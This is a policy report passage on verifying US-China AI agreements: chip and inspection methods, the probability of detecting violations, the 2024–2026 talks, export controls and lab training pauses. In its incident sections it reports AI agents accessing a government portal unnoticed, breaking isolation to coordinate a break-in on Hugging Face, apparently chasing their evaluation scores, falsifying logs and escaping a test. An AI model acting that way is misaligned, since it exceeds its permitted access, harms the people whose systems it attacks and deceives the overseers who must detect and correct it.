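Features built into chips would be the slowest to introduce, because companies might have to replace millions of chips that lack them. Devices for existing chips avoid that delay, but engineers haven't solved all the technical problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would capture the data entering and leaving a group of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware tools by feasibility. Those that a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and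 proof of how a developer trained a model, are still at the research stage.

A simpler tool that could be ready sooner would check where a chip is, though not what it is calculating. The chip sends a signal to a trusted computer at a known location, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that officials do not yet use this method to check exports, but that it could be built with existing technology. Using it on exports would also serve as a trial for a wider agreement.

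Methods that rely on people are the most familiar. Scher notes that the US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and AI laboratories could have them too. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power. Whistleblowing works less well when few people know about a project, and automation would reduce that number further.

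Each country would also have to trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues write that monitoring features in chips have severe security problems, including untrustworthy suppliers. China could reasonably suspect that an American chip with such a feature was also being used to spy, and the United States could suspect that a Chinese chip was sending false reports.

Some of the research is now joint. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, compare verification through human oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. They say that these methods vary in maturity, and that more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies is needed to find arrangements both countries could accept. Their collaboration shows that experts from both sides can work on the problem together, but it doesn't commit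 either government to admit inspectors.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a large study led from Oxford, takes a similar approach to secrecy. Its lead author believes that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). The study covers five families of possible agreements, according to its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to a summary of the same title by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the study, it makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. Those assumptions make its analysis more useful for two countries that expect each other to cheat.

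Vaynman and Volpe therefore describe the present fairly well. Until the newer tools pass serious tests, a limit that depends on knowing what a data centre is training would require either intrusive inspection or considerable trust. Their stronger claim, that AI's barriers to cooperation are "insurmountable", depends on those tools failing. Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every technical problem they identified, but their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and a plausible approach may still fail against a determined government.

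### How quickly a violation would have to come to light

Even a developer may be slow to learn what its own systems have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, and the company did not learn of it until August. OpenAI could examine its own systems freely, whereas a foreign inspector would need permission. The case involved an agent's behaviour rather than a secret training run, and one incident doesn't show how long such discoveries usually take. Still, it makes a duty to notify other governments promptly look harder to meet, because a company can't report an event it doesn't know about.

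Algorithms don't improve much in two months. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by about 17 percent in that time, and if it falls sixfold, by 26 percent. The greater risk is that the training run finishes before the delay ends. A developer with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, so a two-month delay would leave it another month to use the finished model. Shutting down the data centre would not undo the violation, because the developer could already have copied the model elsewhere.

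Inspectors would get much more warning of a new data centre than of misuse of an existing one. A new centre has to be built before anyone can train a model in it, which gives governments time to find it by satellite and object. Misuse of an existing centre could begin and end between two inspections. Occasional satellite photographs can therefore be enough to check a limit on construction, but checking a limit on training requires nearly continuous monitoring inside the building.

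### When imperfect verification is enough

Katzke and Futerman accept that verification would be imperfect, but argue that it could still be enough in an assurance game. It would only have to make each country confident enough that its rival is restrained, even if inspectors missed some violations. Katzke and Futerman expect trust to grow as each country sees the other keep the agreement.

How much an inspection that finds nothing should reassure either country depends on how suspicious that country was beforehand. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is restrained and a 70 percent chance that it has a secret project. Suppose also that inspectors would catch a secret project half the time and never accuse an innocent country. If they find nothing, the chance that China is restrained rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46 percent.

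Whether 46 percent is enough depends on the payoffs. Under Katzke and Futerman's figures, with the apparent printing error corrected, a country needs about 11 percent confidence that the other is also showing restraint. It needs 50 percent in the simple assurance game at the start of this report, and about 83 percent in the version where a restrained country might end up dominated. The table shows how often inspectors would have to catch a secret project for a clean report to make restraint the better choice.

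| Belief in the rival's restraint before inspection | Confidence needed: 1/9 | Confidence needed: 1/2 | Confidence needed: 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No inspection needed | No inspection needed | 70% |
| 30% | No inspection needed | 57% | 91% |
| 10% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

Katzke and Futerman are right that poor verification would be enough under the payoffs they assume. But a government that fears domination and starts out suspicious needs inspectors who catch at least 90 percent of violations. If each of Baker and colleagues' six verification layers had an independent 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 88 percent. The three layers that rely on people and intelligence, which are closest to ready, would catch 66 percent. Those three would probably do worse in practice, because whistleblowing and interviews can both fail if everyone on a project is loyal.

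A cheater would choose the activity that inspectors were least likely to notice. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors catch nine in ten large training runs but only one in ten small ones, a clean report is weak evidence that no small runs took place, and better algorithms make small runs more dangerous each year. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect detection would not be enough to secure cooperation without a penalty for cheating.

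Repeated inspections, even weak ones, could eventually reassure a government that feared domination. If it began with 30 percent confidence that the other side was complying, and its inspectors caught 57 percent of violations each year, its confidence would rise to 50 percent after one clean report, 70 percent after two and 84 percent after three, just above the five sixths it would need. Until the third report, it would have to accept more risk than it liked, perhaps by starting with a modest limit. The inspections would also have to stay equally effective. If the number of chips needed fell by two thirds each year, the run that once needed 90,000 H100s would need about 3,300 after three years, far fewer than satellites can reliably find.

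## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

Since 2024, the United States and China have held talks on AI, declared that people should keep control of certain decisions, and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI development, which would be a much larger commitment, so neither has yet had to decide how much inspection it could accept.

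### A dialogue that lapsed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

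The Lima declaration, a joint statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, required neither side to give up much. A country could secretly break it by letting a computer launch its missiles, which might allow it to retaliate even after an attack had killed its leaders. But a faulty computer could then start a nuclear war, and few leaders would want to let a computer make that decision anyway.

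The two governments never held a second round of talks. After Trump returned to office in early 2025, they did not put one on the agenda, and the dialogue stalled for more than a year. AI development continued in the meantime, with American companies releasing 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to figures that Fudan University cites. The lapse suggests that fear of AI is not enough to keep rivals talking, but only if the new administration was as worried as the old one. It may not have been, since Trump long insisted that regulating AI would help China take the lead.

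### The decision to talk again

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". Trump had been vaguer, telling reporters on the way home that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the whole visit and finds a wider difference. The White House emphasised practical gains, such as sales of aircraft and farm goods, while China emphasised rules for the relationship, including respect for what it calls its core interests. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu thinks they meant different things by it and had agreed to manage their differences rather than settle them. She also expects the new US–China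 Board of Trade to exclude AI and advanced chips, because it seems to cover only non-sensitive goods.

Bessent gave the most specific account of what the AI talks were for. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He was worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, which is a different fear from losing control of it. He also said the United States could hold such talks because it was in the lead.

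A pact against non-state actors would require little of the two rivals, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, although it might be less convenient for China. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and Fudan University says this draws developers around the world towards Chinese technology. A rule that kept the strongest models away from criminals would probably have to restrict such releases. That problem had not yet arisen in May, because the two sides had promised only to talk.

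### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The first session took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, along with progress on tariffs and investment. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

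Xi was in Washington that week for a summit with Trump. They agreed to set up the incident channel and to continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two official accounts similar except in their terms. The Chinese foreign ministry used "AI", while the White House used "SI" and claimed that the leaders had agreed on that term. Chinese officials kept saying "AI". On 28 September, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, was asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

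Neither government has publicly defined an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, VOA reports. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it and might use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

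The Hugging Face break-in suggests that an honest government could also struggle to give a useful warning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those that joined the attack seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the exercise would score them.

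The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials could not have told Beijing whose agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. The agents had also falsified logs, so an early explanation might have been wrong even if it was given in good faith.

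Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted by The Straits Times, calls the hotline a possible "step in the right direction". If AI agents entered sensitive Chinese or American systems, he writes, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would at least let it say so, but the other government would have no equivalent of the ship movements that the Soviet Union could check American claims against in 1967.

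There is little sign that the channel was working by late autumn. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing it. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was operational. A week later, neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two months is not long for such an agreement. The Washington–Moscow hotline took about six months from the American proposal to the signing.

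### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. So far this is an American account of a private conversation, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

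Chinese accounts neither confirm nor deny it. In the version that Global Times (2026) took from the state news agency, Xi asked both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. That version does not mention weapons. Xi's wording is closer than Bessent's to the fear of losing control, but it is too general to check.

Bessent also described the understanding in two very different ways. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would require a person to take part each time a machine chose a target. Later in the interview, he said only that a human should be involved before a "major military operation" begins. A commander could then approve an operation and leave every later choice to machines. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the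 same question about when a human must be involved. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the other would monitor compliance.

A country that broke the strict version could fight faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act before an adversary can. The United States is moving the same way. In September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Both governments are therefore building forces that would make the strict version tempting to break.

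Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

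The two sides had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, udn reports, and were again preparing it through the trade talks. It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said they were expected to settle import duties and the future of their tariff truce there, but it listed nothing on AI for that meeting.

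| Date | Step | Level of agreement | What a party could gain by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Communication | Almost nothing |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Joint statement | Faster retaliation, at the risk of accidental war |
| May 2026 | Decision to open a dialogue | Joint statement | Nothing |
| September 2026 | Dialogue | Communication | A little, by listening and disclosing nothing |
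| September 2026 | Incident channel | Communication | Secrecy about an accident, or cover for an attack |
| November 2026 | Humans in major military decisions | Joint statement, reported by one side | Speed in battle |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Not yet clear | Nothing until the two sides define them |

None of the steps in the table restricts what either country may train, build or research, and none lets one side inspect the other. The incident channel could develop into a duty to notify the other side of incidents, but the two governments have not published how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning.

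### Competition over chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new chip rules. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, and the rules restricted this. The rules also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote them. The head of the Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China.

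The rules were immediately prompted by American investigators' suspicion that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. They may therefore reflect pressure to stop smuggling as well as a wish to widen the American lead.

In May, however, the United States reportedly let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or some 750,000 in all. According to Fudan University, the chips first had to pass through the United States for testing, which increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Bessent said in November that few orders had come, and he thought China wanted to develop its own chips. Both governments were treating the chips as a security problem, since the United States worried that they might strengthen China and China worried that it might depend on the United States for them.

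Bessent sees no conflict between talking and competing. "We must stay ahead," he said in the CNBC interview, arguing that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. His fear of Chinese AI is a reason to race, and the models of a single decision suggest that fear of a rival's systems does not weaken a country's incentive to build its own. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins" and that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

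Beijing does not want others to slow it down either. Its foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rules, and on 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the rules had already slowed some Chinese models. Chinese companies are responding with their own chips, which Alibaba is using to train the next version of its main model.

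If the report is right, the United States slowed Chinese AI in 2026 by acting without China's consent rather than through the two countries' agreements. This approach may also make a later agreement harder to verify, because the United States would find it harder to track chips that Chinese companies design and make at home.

Fudan University calls chips the easiest test to verify of whether both sides are sincere about the dialogue. Neither side did well on it, but the test measures willingness to trade. A government could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still refuse to sell its rival the means to build more of it.

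### Whether fear brought the two sides together

The two governments decided to talk in May, before the Hugging Face break-in in July, so the incidents of 2026 cannot explain their decision. Some officials were already uneasy. Shortly before the Beijing visit, Bessent described recent progress as "a step change in the power of one large language model". But as a remedy he proposed keeping such models away from non-state actors.

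The break-in may have influenced what they agreed on next. In May the American side talked about best practices and criminals, and by late September the two governments had a channel for AI incidents. We would expect this change if the break-in had frightened them, but also if they were improving their crisis communications in general. At the same summit they agreed to speed up work on links between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

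The trade truce explains the form of the dialogue better than fear does. Trade negotiators run the dialogue as part of the trade consultations. China also has a commercial reason to keep relations friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks that Beijing needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is its best hope of doing so. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, which will test this explanation. Trade will look less important as a cause if the truce collapses and the AI dialogue continues, while if both end together, the dialogue was probably a by-product of the truce.

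Personal diplomacy helps explain the timing. Trump and Xi had three summits in seven months, and each produced an announcement about AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, so he had reason to want results abroad. Leaders who need something to announce can choose an AI channel because it requires little of them, whether or not they fear uncontrollable AI.

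American confidence may have mattered too. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. That fits the earlier example of an unequal race, in which the leader gained little by racing if the follower held back. Former American officials say in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington would want that insight even if it feared only China and not uncontrollable AI.

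Trump's change of tone is harder to explain without fear. He had resisted regulation for years, but in November he said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super". He also had other reasons to sound cautious. Technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had turned against unlimited construction of data centres. Fear probably helped put accidents on the agenda in September, but the evidence that it created the dialogue is much weaker.

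### The laboratories' own pauses

Some American companies paused some of their AI training in 2026 without a treaty. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that kind of training on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some tests and its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

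OpenAI stopped again in late September, this time more broadly. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had further safeguards.

These pauses are evidence for part of the claim. The companies stopped without inspections to force them and without waiting for Chinese companies to do the same. The pauses fit the model in which a second racer adds to the danger, since a company that has just seen its agents attack a stranger knows a good deal about the danger it adds. They are also an example of Sheehan's safety in parallel, but by companies instead of governments.

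But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, too short a time to be likely to decide who reaches AGI first, so they don't show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead. The companies also had to consider lawsuits, customers and the threat of regulation, and an executive with no fear of a larger catastrophe might have stopped for those reasons alone. A company can also restart whenever it likes, but a limit between governments would have to hold even when one of them wanted to resume.

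It is unclear whether Chinese developers did anything comparable. Late in the year, Alibaba was still training its next flagship model and DeepSeek was reportedly doing the same, though both could have taken shorter safety pauses. They may also have had less reason to stop, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. The Chinese government did propose restricting exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. This could keep dangerous tools from foreign criminals, and it could also be a response to American export controls, but it would not stop Chinese laboratories from building the tools.

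### Near the limit or a first step

Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead, he argues, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to freeze the race where it stands. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned after Shenzhen against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

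Others expect small steps to lead to larger ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Paul Triolo said the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, if the two sides can protect sensitive information passed through it.

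None of these analysts expects a limit on development soon, but they disagree about whether a modest agreement prepares the way for a demanding one. The lapse of 2025 is a reason to doubt that it does, because the Geneva talks and the Lima statement did not lead even to a second meeting. The incident channel may last longer if it acquires permanent staff and procedures, which the Geneva talks do not seem to have had.

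In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is consistent with this suggestion. If each country made such tests compulsory, the other could at least see when a company released a model, though not how well the company had tested it. A developer that cut the tests short would reach the market sooner. Such a rule would also not cover models that companies run only inside their laboratories, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.
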